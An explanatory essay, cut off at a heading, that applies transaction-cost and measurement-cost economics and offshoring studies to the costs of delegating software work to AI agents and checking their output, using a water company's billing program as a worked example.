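# What the economics of outsourcing and contracting teaches about delegating work to AI agents

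## Delegated work and the economists' terms for it

Delegation means giving a task to someone else and leaving them some freedom in how to do it. It saves time and often provides a skill that the person delegating lacks, but that person seldom watches the work happen and often cannot judge it afterwards. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1930s, mostly through contracts between employers and employees and between firms and suppliers. Companies have now begun to give whole tasks to AI systems. The economists' vocabulary is a natural starting point for describing this, though some of the terms fit software better than others.

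Suppose a water company needs a new billing program. The program has to turn meter readings into monthly bills, apply the right tariff to each household, subtract a discount for pensioners, and split the bill when a tenant moves out mid-month. The company is the principal, the party that wants the work done and bears the consequences, such as complaints about wrong bills. It can give the job to a programmer on its staff, contract with a software firm abroad, or use an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input.

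Economists usually call whoever does the work "the agent". Since that word now also names a kind of software, "contractor" is clearer for a human or firm that the principal pays to do the work, such as the software firm abroad. Using an AI agent involves two more parties, the provider and the checker. The provider is the company that trains, runs or sells the AI agent. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that some providers build their own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, while others customise models from such companies, so one AI agent may come from two firms. The checker is the person who inspects the AI agent's work before anyone uses it. At the water company, this might be an accounts clerk who recalculates a sample of bills by hand.

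The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, likens ordinary language models to copilots, which produce text on request, and AI agents to autopilots. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, orders groceries and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The start-up Cognition offers Devin, an agent meant to work as a software engineer, which is roughly what the water company would be looking for. Kolt also lists business uses with limited human involvement, such as managing entire sales pipelines and interviewing customers about products. The article does not count how many firms use AI agents this way, and most of the products in it date from 2024 and 2025, so the list is a minimum for late 2026.

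### Why firms have employees, and what transactions cost

Whether to use an employee or an outside supplier is an old question. Economic theory held that prices coordinate production. For example, labour moves to where it earns more until the difference in pay disappears. Inside a firm, however, a workman changes departments because his boss tells him to. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist, with bosses directing the work, if prices can coordinate it.

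Coase argued that firms exist because using the market costs something. The buyer has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Coase rejected two other explanations. Some people might accept less pay to work under direction, but most seem to prefer being their own master. Others might enjoy giving orders, but then they would pay to do it, and in most cases bosses are paid.

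Work that stretches over time adds another cost, as the billing program shows. The water company does not know which discounts it will offer in two years. The choice will matter a great deal to the company, though it may not matter to the programmer who has to code them. The company therefore does better with a contract that describes the service in general terms and leaves the details for later. Coase saw employment as this kind of contract. The employee agrees to obey directions within limits for a certain pay, and the contract need only set the limits. He thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

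Directing people has costs too, which is why one giant firm does not run the whole economy. An entrepreneur who takes on more work makes worse use of people and materials. On Coase's account, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or in another firm.

Economists now use the term "transaction costs", which Coase did not use in 1937. According to *Transaction Costs* (Allen, 1999), he never went beyond giving examples of what it covers, and two definitions developed in the absence of his own. The narrower one covers only the cost of trading across a market, while the broader one covers the cost of establishing and maintaining property rights anywhere, inside a firm as well as between firms. The broader definition is more useful for delegated work, since a manager also has to monitor a programmer employed by the same firm.

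Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in their chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), give a fuller list of transaction costs. These are the costs of deciding, planning and negotiating what each party will do, of changing plans and settling disputes when circumstances change, and of making sure that the parties perform as agreed. They also include the losses from bad agreements and weak enforcement. For the billing program, they include weeks of calls with the offshore firm about who qualifies as a pensioner, an argument over who pays for changes when a tax rate moves, and the afternoon somebody spends recalculating bills to check them. The recalculation is a measurement cost, the cost of finding out the quality or quantity of what one has received. The economist Yoram Barzel built a separate theory on measurement costs.

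The concept of a transaction cost is so broad that it can explain too much. Milgrom and Roberts complain that whenever an arrangement looks wasteful, someone can claim that the observer has overlooked a transaction cost. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) grants that the idea earned a bad name this way. His remedy is to consider only transaction costs that differ between ways of organising the work, and to require the theory to predict which work will be organised in which way.

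Williamson assumes that people have limited foresight and cannot write a contract that covers every event. He also assumes that they mostly keep their promises, but may stop when the stakes are high and the contract does not cover the case, which he calls opportunism. He then asks how complex a transaction is, how often events disturb it, and how far it depends on assets that lose value in any other use. This last property, asset specificity, is central to his theory. After a year on the billing program, the offshore firm knows the water company's tariffs better than anyone, and that knowledge is worth little to its other clients. Twenty firms could have bid at the start, but at renewal there is in effect only one. If a new tax then forces a rewrite, each side can hold out for better terms at the other's expense.

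Williamson therefore predicts that standard work will go to the market, where a supplier keeps what it earns and has strong reasons to be efficient. Work that depends on specific assets and is open to serious disturbance will go inside the firm, where incentives are weaker but a common boss can settle disputes. He argues that the company could not get both advantages by buying the offshore firm, leaving it to run as before, and stepping in only when that is worthwhile, because nobody could rely on the promise to leave it alone. The company would control the accounts and could shift the programmers' earnings to itself, and the programmers would have less reason to look after equipment they no longer owned.

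By 2006 researchers had published more than 800 empirical tests of the theory, and the reviews that Williamson cites found them broadly favourable. That is considerable support, even though Williamson founded the theory, but it concerns organisations made up of people. Economists also disagree about which cost determines whether an organisation does work itself or contracts it out. Milgrom and Roberts emphasise the cost of bargaining over short-term arrangements, which they weigh against the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for private benefit.

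Williamson did not consider AI agents, so their place in his scheme has to be inferred from his terms. The water company directs an AI agent much as it directs an employee, giving general instructions and filling in the details later, without negotiating before each instruction. But it buys the service from a provider on a market, and any dispute is with that provider. Asset specificity seems to carry over to that relationship. Milgrom and Roberts describe a firm that rents a computer system and spends money on software and training for it. The firm would lose much of that investment if it switched to an incompatible system. A company that has arranged its routines around one provider's AI agent may be in a similar position.

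Shahidi and colleagues use Coase differently. They argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, and that this may shift the line between what firms make and what they buy. Their AI agents do the transacting, whereas the agent in the billing example does the programming, and the company still bears the cost of instructing it and checking its work.

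### What one side knows and the other does not

Asymmetric information means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. The offshore firm knows how good its programmers are and how carefully they tested the program, but the water company does not. If the company went abroad because nobody on its staff could write the code, its staff could hardly judge these things themselves. Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1968 that a principal selects someone for their specialised knowledge and therefore can never hope to check their performance completely.

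Before the deal, this ignorance can lead to adverse selection, in which one party knows its own quality and the other does not. Ten firms bid for the billing program, and all claim experience with utilities. A low bid may come from an efficient firm or from one that will put beginners on the job. If the company can't tell which and offers everyone a middling price, the best firms have reason to look for work elsewhere, and the remaining bidders are worse on average than the original ten.

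Moral hazard arises after the deal, when one party serves itself at the other's expense through an action the other cannot observe. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives the example of a driver who may become more careless when fully insured. In the billing case, the offshore firm might test the ordinary bills, skip the tenants who move out mid-month, and report that testing is complete. An employee could do the same. Holmström (2016), in *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, names two difficulties behind such problems: the parties' preferences do not align, and the principal measures performance imperfectly. The exact conditions matter a good deal when an AI agent makes the mistake.

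According to Kolt, both kinds of ignorance also arise with AI agents. A company may be unable to tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised business task, or afterwards whether it did the task well. The company's uncertainty is real, but it is less clear that it is always asymmetric. A provider presumably has test results that the water company has not seen, but it has probably never tried its AI agent on this company's tariffs, so it may know as little as the company does about how well the agent would handle them.

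The last term is "contractible measure", a measure that both parties and an outside judge can observe, so that payment can depend on it. The idea rests on a general point in Milgrom and Roberts that parties can enforce only terms that depend on information they share and a court can verify. Payment could depend on whether the new program's total for March equals the old system's total, but not on whether another programmer will find the code easy to change in five years, although the company may care about that more.

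Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons why contracts remain incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every contingency, and even when they can foresee one, it is often cheaper to deal with it once it happens. Ordinary language is also ambiguous, so a longer contract with finer distinctions may give them more to argue about.

When the water company uses an AI agent, it can write a contractible measure only into its contract with the provider. The restatement of American agency law that Kolt cites reserves the legal role of agent for individuals, organisations and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. A program that can do neither cannot make a binding promise to the company.

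### Who wants to be paid

The employee and the offshore firm both want money, now and in the future, and much of the economics of contracts depends on this. The water company can pay more for good work, withhold payment for bad work, or take its business elsewhere. Even a fixed salary gives the employee some incentive to do good work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1982 analysis by Holmström in which an employee whose current pay does not depend explicitly on performance still works hard, because good work now brings a higher salary later. This incentive may be too strong early in a career and too weak later. The offshore firm, similarly, wants its contract renewed and a recommendation to the next client.

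An AI agent earns no wage and has no career. The water company could write a bonus into the agent's instructions, but nobody would receive it. Kolt concludes that pay-for-performance schemes do not readily apply to AI agents, citing a remark by the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that robots do not necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest as limited, though growing.

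The provider, however, wants revenue. For-profit corporations develop the most advanced AI agents, and Kolt warns that an AI agent with no interests of its own may still fail to put its user first, for instance by using the user's confidential information to train new models that the user never requested. The water company can stop buying from the provider, just as it can drop the offshore firm, but the loss will affect only the provider, not the AI agent. A remedy that relies on pay or the hope of future work therefore has to target the provider or the salaried clerk who checks the bills.

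## Measurement cost: who inspects, and what inspection does to a market

The clerk who recalculates water bills by hand is measuring what the company has received. Almost every exchange needs some such measuring, which the seller can do before the sale or the buyer can do before or after it. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, argued that it matters a good deal which side does it. Buyers left to inspect for themselves often inspect too much, and Barzel thought many familiar business arrangements exist to prevent this. He wrote about fruit, cars and books, but his reasoning is useful for AI agents, whose work costs little to produce and often a lot to check.

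### Why buyers inspect too many oranges

Barzel's main example is a shopper who buys oranges for their juice. Shops sell oranges by weight, which a scale measures easily, but the skin hides the juice. Suppose the juice is all equally good and only the amount varies. Buyer and seller can both estimate the amount, and a more accurate estimate takes more effort. The seller sorts the oranges into as many bins as he likes, posts a price for each bin, and lets shoppers pick any orange from it.

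A shopper who accepts only oranges from the top quarter of a bin has to inspect four, on average, for each one she buys. Her full cost per orange is the posted price plus four inspections, or three if she settles for the top third. She gains more from picking when the oranges vary more in quality, because she can put back a terrible orange as easily as a mediocre one and buy an excellent one at the same posted price.

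Barzel gives no figures, but invented ones show why excess measurement is wasteful. In this example, the oranges in a bin hold between 60 and 100 millilitres of juice, with every amount equally common, and a millilitre is worth one cent. An orange taken at random holds 80 millilitres on average, and one from the top quarter holds 95. Finding one from the top quarter takes four inspections on average, so if each costs 1.25 cents, the shopper spends 5 cents to gain 15. Her picking produces no juice, so the 15 cents come from the seller or the next shopper, and the 5 cents of effort are lost. The next shopper will then handle some of the same oranges again.

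Competition moves the work to the seller, who needs to inspect each orange only once. With the same figures, he could sort the oranges into four bins, each covering a 10-millilitre range of juice. A shopper who holds out for the top half of a bin now gains 2.5 cents of juice but spends 2.5 cents on two inspections. No other way of picking does better, so she may as well take the nearest orange. The total cost of inspection falls from 5 cents to 1.25 cents per orange sold. Barzel concludes that sellers will sort just finely enough to stop buyers from sorting.

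Oddly, buyers end up better off if inspection becomes more expensive for them alone. At 2.5 cents an inspection, sorting the goods into two bins is enough to stop buyers from picking through them, so the seller sorts less and competition makes the seller pass the saving on to buyers. Barzel thinks the diamond company De Beers exploited this when it chose the stones for its approved dealers and did not let them pick among different offerings.

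The result holds only if buyers can still tell one shop from another. A shopper inspects once to choose a shop and again to choose an orange. If the first inspection becomes harder too, a shop can overcharge more easily, and buyers have to rely on experience or the shop's reputation. Barzel's argument also works best for goods that vary in only one respect. Most goods vary in several, and a seller who sorted by all of them might need a separate bin for every item, so buyers will still pick by whatever the seller did not sort for.

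When buyers do not trust the seller to choose for them, the loss may go beyond the effort they spend inspecting. *Measurement Costs and the Market for Variable Quality Commodities*, by Barzel and Stephany, models a seller who charges one price for a whole batch because pricing each item would cost too much. The price starts above the average value, but buyers still come because they can search for the best items. As they take those, the average quality of the remaining stock falls and the seller has to lower the price. Buyers who can inspect cheaply drive out those who would pay more for the goods but find inspection costly, and in bad enough cases there is no market at all. These are mathematical results, which Barzel and Stephany had not yet finished testing on data.

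### Five ways to save on inspection

A warranty moves inspection to the time of use, when it often takes almost no effort. A driver discovers a faulty gearbox by driving the car. Without a warranty, buyers would examine several new cars before choosing one, so a maker that offers one can charge for sparing them that work as well as for the expected repairs. According to Barzel, used cars seldom carry warranties because the dealer cannot easily tell whether the buyer caused the fault.

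Share contracts remove the need to estimate a value in advance. If publishers bid fixed sums for a novel, each would have to research how well it might sell, although the sales will reveal this anyway. With a royalty, the publisher and author only have to agree on a percentage. Reducing risk, the usual explanation for sharing, is less convincing because a fixed sum would protect the author better, and a publisher with many books could easily bear the risk. Barzel also predicts that royalties will be more common for new authors than for established ones, whereas the risk explanation implies the opposite. The drawback of sharing is that a publisher who keeps only part of the revenue will advertise less.

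Buyers can rely on a brand instead of inspecting the goods because the seller fears losing future sales. If a canner is known for uniform peas, shoppers don't have to test them again every season, and one bad tin harms everything sold under the name. Selling better peas at the old price would also cause trouble, because shoppers would start picking through the tins again.

Sellers can also suppress information. Grocers sell apples in opaque bags, and a customer who trusts the grocer to fill them fairly will pay the average value and save the time of choosing. Barzel similarly explains the American Medical Association's restrictions on advertising by doctors as a way to discourage patients from comparing doctors. But doctors would also want such restrictions to protect themselves from competition, so this example supports him only weakly.

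The last device is integration into one firm. If every worker on a production line were a separate firm, buying the half-finished product from the worker before and selling it to the worker after, nobody would shirk, since each would earn whatever value he added. But each would have to judge the half-finished product he bought, and where that is difficult, he would have to watch the previous worker make it. The third worker would have to watch the first as well as the second, because the second would gain by exaggerating what the first had done. A firm that employs all three watches each of them once, but it pays for inputs such as time, so it has to deal with shirking.

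Barzel therefore predicts that firms will trade at points where output is easy to measure, and that steps whose output is hard to measure will stay inside one firm. His evidence is thin. He observes that grocers buy cookies, which change little on the shelf, but for bread they only rent shelf space to bakeries, and he calls the comparison casual. He says his examples illustrate the theory and do not test it.

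### Measurement cost against asset specificity

Williamson expected firms to integrate when work depends on specialised assets. Barzel (2005), in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, claims that measurement cost is a more general idea and easier to apply. A specialised asset earns a quasi-rent, the amount it earns in its present use beyond what it could earn elsewhere. The offshore firm's knowledge of the water company's tariffs earns one, and Williamson worries that the two sides will fight over it. Barzel sees this fight as one case of the larger problem of things being hard to measure. If both sides could easily establish who was entitled to what, they could write it into a contract and would have less reason to merge.

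Williamson's and Barzel's theories often agree, but *Measurement Costs and Governance* (Zylbersztajn, 2018) shows where they differ. If only the offshore firm understands the tariffs but anyone can check the bills, Williamson's theory predicts integration and Barzel's predicts a contract. If twenty firms could do the work equally well but nobody can judge how easy the code will be to adapt in five years, Williamson's theory predicts a purchase on the market and Barzel's predicts integration.

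A defender of Williamson would answer that measuring the work does not settle what happens when circumstances change. Williamson stresses in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that two separate firms must then both agree to any change. Even with perfect information about last month's bills, the water company will not know what to pay for a rewrite when a new tax arrives. Barzel could reply that the fair price of the rewrite is also hard to measure. That may be true, but if every disagreement over price counts as a measurement problem, it is difficult to say what would count against his theory.

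The defender can also point to Zylbersztajn, who finds far more empirical work on asset specificity than on measurement, and reports Williamson's complaint that measurement theorists don't make clear where the difficulties lie. But the larger number of studies doesn't settle the question, because a study that finds firms integrating around specialised assets counts against Barzel only if the output was easy to measure. Standards might provide a better test. In *Standards and the Form of Agreement*, Barzel (2004) predicts that a new standard will lead to more contracts and less integration by making it clearer what the parties are exchanging. If that happened while the equipment stayed as specialised as before, it would favour Barzel. Williamson thought the field would eventually need to treat asset specificity and measurement together.

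An AI agent bought off the shelf is close to the second disputed case. Several providers offer similar products, the buyer has invested little in any of them, and the output may be hard to judge. Barzel's theory seems to recommend integration here, but his reasons concern people and transfer poorly to AI agents. This is an inference from his argument, not something he considered. An employee gains little by passing off bad work as good, and a boss can watch the employee's hours and effort. An AI agent already earns nothing by deceiving the company, and the time it spends on a program is weak evidence of whether the pensioners' discount is right. If the water company bought the provider, its clerk would still have the same bills to check.

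### Picking the best of several attempts

Buyers' sorting of oranges has a closer counterpart in work delegated to AI. The water company can ask an AI agent to write the same program several times, inspect every version and keep the best. As with oranges, if one version in four is good enough, the company will inspect four on average for each one it uses.

This kind of picking is less clearly wasteful. The shopper leaves a worse bin for the next customer, but the water company does not, because the AI agent can write a new version for anyone who asks. If the company pays for every version, including those it rejects, it also has no reason to order too many. A flat monthly fee brings back some of Barzel's problem, since the company then picks at the provider's expense. Customers also duplicate each other's work when choosing a seller. A hundred utilities may each spend a week finding out whether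 the same AI agent can handle tariffs.

In Barzel's market the seller would take over the sorting, and a provider can do some of that. It can discard programs that do not run, or generate several and return the one that scores best on its own tests. But it cannot tell whether a program treats a pensioner who moves out mid-month as the water company intends. Only the company knows that, and another utility may want something different. Barzel concluded that sellers do the measuring, but he assumed that inspection costs them no more than it costs buyers. That assumption often fails for work made to order, whether by a person or an AI agent, and the buyer then has to inspect the work or explain in advance what to look for.

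Buyers who can't practically inspect the quality they want often inspect something else. Shoppers judge apples by their redness because redder apples tend to taste better. If a chemical makes apples redder without improving them, growers will use it, and a grower who refuses will lose more revenue than he saves. Barzel notes that the grower need not know he is wasting anything, since he only responds to prices. A similar problem arises when traders buy farm products by written specification alone. People in the trade call such goods "garbage" grade even though they meet every requirement, and Barzel suggests that producers neglect whatever the specification leaves out. A clerk who approves a program because the code is tidy and the summary sounds confident likewise risks getting those features without a better program.

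### When delegation pays

Measurement cost can decide whether it makes sense to delegate a task at all. Delegation to an AI agent pays, on average, if

fee + checking + redoing the errors caught + loss from the errors missed < cost of doing the work oneself.

Suppose a company has a small job, adding a discount to its billing program. The figures here are illustrative. A staff programmer would cost $200. An AI agent costs $5 and gets the job wrong 20% of the time. A check costs $60 and catches 80% of the errors. When it catches one, the programmer does the job for $200. An error that gets through costs $1,000 in refunds and complaints.

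The check catches an error in 16% of jobs, which adds $32 on average for redoing the work. It misses an error in 4% of jobs, which adds $40. The table shows the total and three variations.

| Arrangement | Fee | Checking | Redoing caught errors | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent with a $60 check | $5 | $60 | $32 | $40 | $137 |
| AI agent with no check | $5 | $0 | $0 | $200 | $205 |
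| AI agent with a $130 check | $5 | $130 | $32 | $40 | $207 |
| Free AI agent with a $130 check | $0 | $130 | $32 | $40 | $202 |

Delegation saves $63 a job with the cheaper check and loses money without any check. If checking costs $130, the company should leave the job to its programmer. A lower fee wouldn't change that, because even a free AI agent would save only $5 and leave the total above $200. In this example, delegation saves money only if a check costs less than $123.

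As an AI agent improves, checking its work can cost more than it saves. At an error rate of 5%, delegation costs $83 with the $60 check and $55 without it. The check stops paying for itself once the error rate falls below about 9%. A company that minimises its average cost will therefore stop checking while the agent still makes a fair number of errors, all of which will reach customers. Whether that is sensible depends mostly on the $1,000 assumed cost of a mistake. If a mistake could lead to a lawsuit or affect every household at once, the company should use a much larger figure, and the check will be worth keeping.

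The company can also return rejected work to the AI agent instead of giving it to the programmer. Each new attempt costs $65, including the check, and the average total falls from $137 to $125. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent misunderstood who counts as a pensioner, it may make the same mistake every time, and the company will pay for more checks without getting a usable program. Repeated attempts would also be expensive if only one in four were acceptable, because the company would then spend $260 on fees and checks for each version it kept, more than the programmer costs.

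The condition leaves out three things that matter in practice. The programmer makes mistakes too, and if 5% of her jobs contained an error that cost $1,000, doing the work in-house would cost $250 instead of $200. Checks also reject some good work. And someone has to estimate the error rate, which requires checking.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu on the limits of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, February 2026) makes the same comparison for a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The paper argues that as machines can do more tasks, growth will depend less on intelligence than on people's capacity to check the results.

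The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Difficulty is roughly the number of things one must measure to get the task right. The cost to verify is the checker's wage multiplied by the feedback delay and divided by the checker's experience. The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the decision was good. The whole delay counts, even if the checker spends only an hour reading, because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known.

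Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify it when verifying it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for safety on that task. These two limits divide tasks into four zones. The examples in the table apply the zones to the water company and do not come from the paper.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
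|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: monthly bills that the clerk can compare with the old system's | Runaway Risk Zone: a 30-year plan for replacing pipes |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a burst pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: keeping the trust of a regulator over many years |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues use it as their main gauge of risk, but it can mislead, as they partly acknowledge. If agents can do 60% of tasks and people can verify 60%, the gap is zero. Yet only 40% of tasks may be in both groups, which leaves 20% that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. These tasks make up the Runaway Risk Zone, and their share of all tasks is a better measure of risk than the gap.

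The model fits a pattern Barzel would have expected. Catalini and colleagues observe that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds. But a task can meet the model's two limits and still fail the delegation condition. The $5 fee is well below the programmer's $200, and the $130 check might be within the budget, but adding the cost of errors brought the total to $207, more than the programmer would charge. Neither of the model's costs includes an error rate, so the budget has to account for how often the AI agent fails.

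The paper's most important premise is that computing power will keep growing while human checking cannot keep up, because people's hours are limited and experience takes years to build. More experienced checkers won't make checking cheaper if their pay rises faster than their experience. For example, if an expert works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to decline, because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that firms are now automating. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their account, but it measures employment, not the ability to check.

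Part of the premise is true by definition. Once someone has turned a check into a measurable procedure, such as a software test, the model counts it as execution, which machines can do, and no longer as verification. Human verification is whatever remains, so it depends on human time. But the amount that remains can shrink. If the water company writes a test that compares ten thousand new bills with the old system's, the clerk no longer has to recalculate them. The paper allows for this by recommending tools that make an AI agent's behaviour easier to inspect, and by noting that people can check some results, such as a mathematical proof, without understanding how the machine found them. Checks that take less human time could keep pace with automation in some fields, and then the gap need not widen there.

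A more ambitious solution is to have one AI system check another, so that the cost of checking also falls with the price of computing. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that companies already do this, and that Catalini thinks it creates false confidence. If the system that writes a program and the system that checks it share assumptions, both can miss the same error. In the model, the share of work that appears verified then rises while the work drifts further from what people wanted.

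In the billing example, an automated check can be worth using even if it shares the AI agent's blind spots and catches far fewer errors than a person would. Suppose the check costs $2. If it catches 80% of errors, as the clerk does, delegation costs $79 a job. If it catches only 30% because of shared blind spots, delegation costs $159, which is more than the $137 with the clerk but less than the $205 with no check. The automated check beats the clerk if it catches more than about 44% of errors. The greater danger is that the company believes the check catches 80% of errors when it catches 30%, and gives the AI agent work in which a missed error costs far more than $1,000. To measure the true rate, the company needs some checks that do not share the blind spots, such as a sample of bills that the clerk still works out by hand.

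Catalini and colleagues do not estimate from data how strongly such errors coincide, how large verification budgets are, or how long feedback takes. They represent the problem of coinciding errors with a multiplier that they assume is much larger than one. Their plotted curves are illustrations, and they leave the full mathematics of several extensions to a later version. The model identifies the quantities that would determine whether checking falls behind, but its prediction that the gap will widen depends on how fast those quantities change, and the equations do not determine those rates.

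## The hidden costs of coordinating and monitoring outsourced work

Adding one discount to a billing program takes a few sentences to explain, so the delegation condition could leave out the time spent explaining it. On a larger job that time matters. If the water company hires an offshore firm to write the whole program, its staff must put the tariff rules in writing, teach the programmers how the old system works, and answer their questions for months. Companies that sent software work abroad in the 1990s and 2000s spent a great deal of staff time this way, and many had not planned for it.

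Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, define extra costs as all the time, effort and resources that a client spends beyond its payments to the contractor. They distinguish four kinds:

- Specification and design costs come from describing what the software must do and, sometimes, how its parts should fit together.
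- Knowledge transfer costs come from teaching the contractor's staff about the client's business and existing systems.
- Coordination costs come from dividing the work and keeping both sides' staff in step.
- Control costs come from making sure that the contractor delivers what the client needs, either by checking results or by observing the work.

Only control costs correspond to Barzel's measurement cost. When the client's staff redo part of the work, their time is also a cost.

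A client can lower some of these costs by accepting higher ones elsewhere. The water company could teach the offshore programmers how pensioner discounts work and let them settle the details, or it could write out every rule so precisely that they never need to understand the discount. Teaching takes less writing, but the company loses the benefit if the programmers leave.

A cost is hidden only if the company did not expect it, though some authors use the term for all of these costs. A year of supervision is a large extra cost, but it is not hidden if the company budgeted for it correctly.

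### Six projects at a German bank

Dibbern and colleagues studied six software projects that a large German bank had outsourced to Indian contractors. Three projects created new software and three maintained existing systems, and five of the six had a fixed price. The researchers interviewed 27 people, mostly managers and team members at the bank but also some of the contractors' staff. They could only rate the extra costs from low to high, because the bank had not consistently recorded how much time its employees spent. One project manager said nobody looked at the project's business case again after the team had calculated it.

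The table ranks the projects by how much they required the contractor to know about this particular bank.

| Project | Rank by bank-specific knowledge | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | 1 (most) | High |
| New billing system for corporate customers | 2 | High |
| Maintaining an old payment platform | 3 | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | 4 | Medium to high |
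| Maintaining corporate customers' access software | 5 | Low |
| New web portal with market information | 6 (least) | Low to medium |

The bank had developed its current-account system over almost 30 years, and it contained business rules that even the responsible department no longer knew about. The plan gave 60% of the work to the contractor, but according to a manager on the business side, the bank's own people ended up doing 70%. The web portal was much easier to hand over. Its programmers had to display market data but weren't expected to understand how the bank calculated the rates.

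The corporate billing system most resembles the water company's program, since it had to handle flexible prices and rebates. The contractor wrote the functional specifications, but the bank found many gaps when it inspected them and took back everything except the programming. The bank's project manager said that coordinating the contractor's staff on site required three more people and easily added €600,000. The manager's estimate is the only substantial sum of money in the study.

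Experience with the client helped when it came from related work. The access software ranked fifth for bank-specific knowledge but had the lowest extra costs, and the contractor's project leader had already worked on a related project for the bank. The contractor on the current-account system had also worked for the bank, but on very different projects, and that system's extra costs were still high.

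One explanation for why bank-specific knowledge raised the costs is opportunism, in Williamson's sense. The contractor may invest too little in learning the client's business, or quietly move its people to another client's project, so the client has to supervise it closely. Dibbern and colleagues compared this with a simpler explanation, that the contractor is willing but does not understand the business. The bank's employees mostly described the second. They found the Indian staff highly motivated, but the software often fell short because the developers had misunderstood the requirements, so the bank spent more time looking for errors.

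The exception was staffing. Contractors supplied many recent graduates and replaced people often, and the bank had to explain its systems again to each replacement. Dibbern and colleagues think this may count as opportunism, because the contractors should have disclosed their staffing problems before signing.

Interviews can't fully separate the two explanations. A contractor that secretly saved effort would deliver much the same faulty software as one that had misunderstood, and its representatives probably wouldn't admit it. The contractors' staff were also more guarded than the bank's. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that an honest contractor can be expensive to supervise. The cost of supervising AI agents, then, need not depend on whether they have interests of their own.

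Distance also added to the costs. Complicated questions took several rounds of calls and emails, and the bank flew its own people to India for the current-account and billing projects. Language caused minor problems, and the researchers found no evidence that time zones caused any. Several German interviewees said misunderstandings arose because Indian staff were reluctant to question instructions, but a contractor's representative on the billing project said culture was never a problem. The three researchers all worked at a German university and acknowledge that cultural bias may have affected their analysis.

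The six projects cannot show how common high extra costs are, because the researchers deliberately chose some expensive projects and some cheap ones, all from one company. They also compared the projects with each other rather than with work done in-house.

### How far savings fall short of forecasts

A larger survey gives a better idea of how often companies misjudge these costs. *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) analysed 531 cases in which 183 American and European firms had moved services such as IT, call centres and engineering abroad. About half used outside contractors, and the rest used the firm's own foreign offices. The study calculated the shortfall in each case by subtracting the achieved saving from the expected saving, both as a percentage of total costs. A firm that expected to save 30% and saved 20% had a shortfall of 10 percentage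 points.

The average shortfall was 6.7 points. In 52% of cases the firm reported no shortfall, in 27% it missed its target by up to 10 points, and in about 21% it missed by more. Larsen and colleagues removed the few cases in which savings beat expectations, which raises the average. But the survey relied on what firms reported, and a manager who never compared the business case with the outcome, like the one at the German bank, may report that the plan worked even if savings fell short, which would lower the average.

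Savings fell short of expectations by an average of 7.9 points with outside contractors and 5.3 points with the firm's own foreign offices. Firms achieved about the same savings either way, but they had expected more from contractors. Perhaps they expected more because a low bid is easier to see than the staff time the contract requires.

Larsen and colleagues attribute the errors to complexity. As a firm spreads its work over more units, the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of units. Adding a sixth team to five raises the number of possible pairs from ten to fifteen, and the manager planning it may not foresee every pair that will have to coordinate. For work done in a firm's own foreign offices, the shortfall grew with the number of countries, services and employees involved. With outside contractors, it was larger when the task was more complex or depended heavily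 on the client firm's internal processes. Standardised services had smaller shortfalls. This fits the pattern at the German bank, where the web portal was easier to hand over than the billing system.

The statistical model explains only about 20% of the variation in forecast error among the outsourced cases. Its measure of task complexity is also coarse, because service providers rated each type of service and the model gave every case of that type the average rating. The measure can therefore distinguish engineering from call centres, but not a difficult engineering project from an easy one.

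An earlier survey, *The Hidden Costs of IT Outsourcing* (Barthélemy, 2001, MIT Sloan Management Review), covered 50 companies and counted about 14% of their outsourcing operations as failures. When the companies signed their contracts, they believed they understood all the major costs, but they were largely unaware of some, such as the cost of moving to a new contractor. Many also tried to spend as little as possible on choosing a contractor. Barthélemy argued that a more careful search reduces hidden costs throughout the contract and saves considerable expense later. His evidence comes from company interviews, and companies that search carefully may also manage their contractors better, which could explain some of the savings.

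These studies don't isolate the cost of checking outsourced work. Larsen and colleagues measured shortfalls against forecasts, which could come from travel or training costs as easily as from inspection. The bank study comes closer because it treats control as a separate item, but it combines control with coordination in the final ratings and doesn't estimate the cost of either.

### A budget for the billing program

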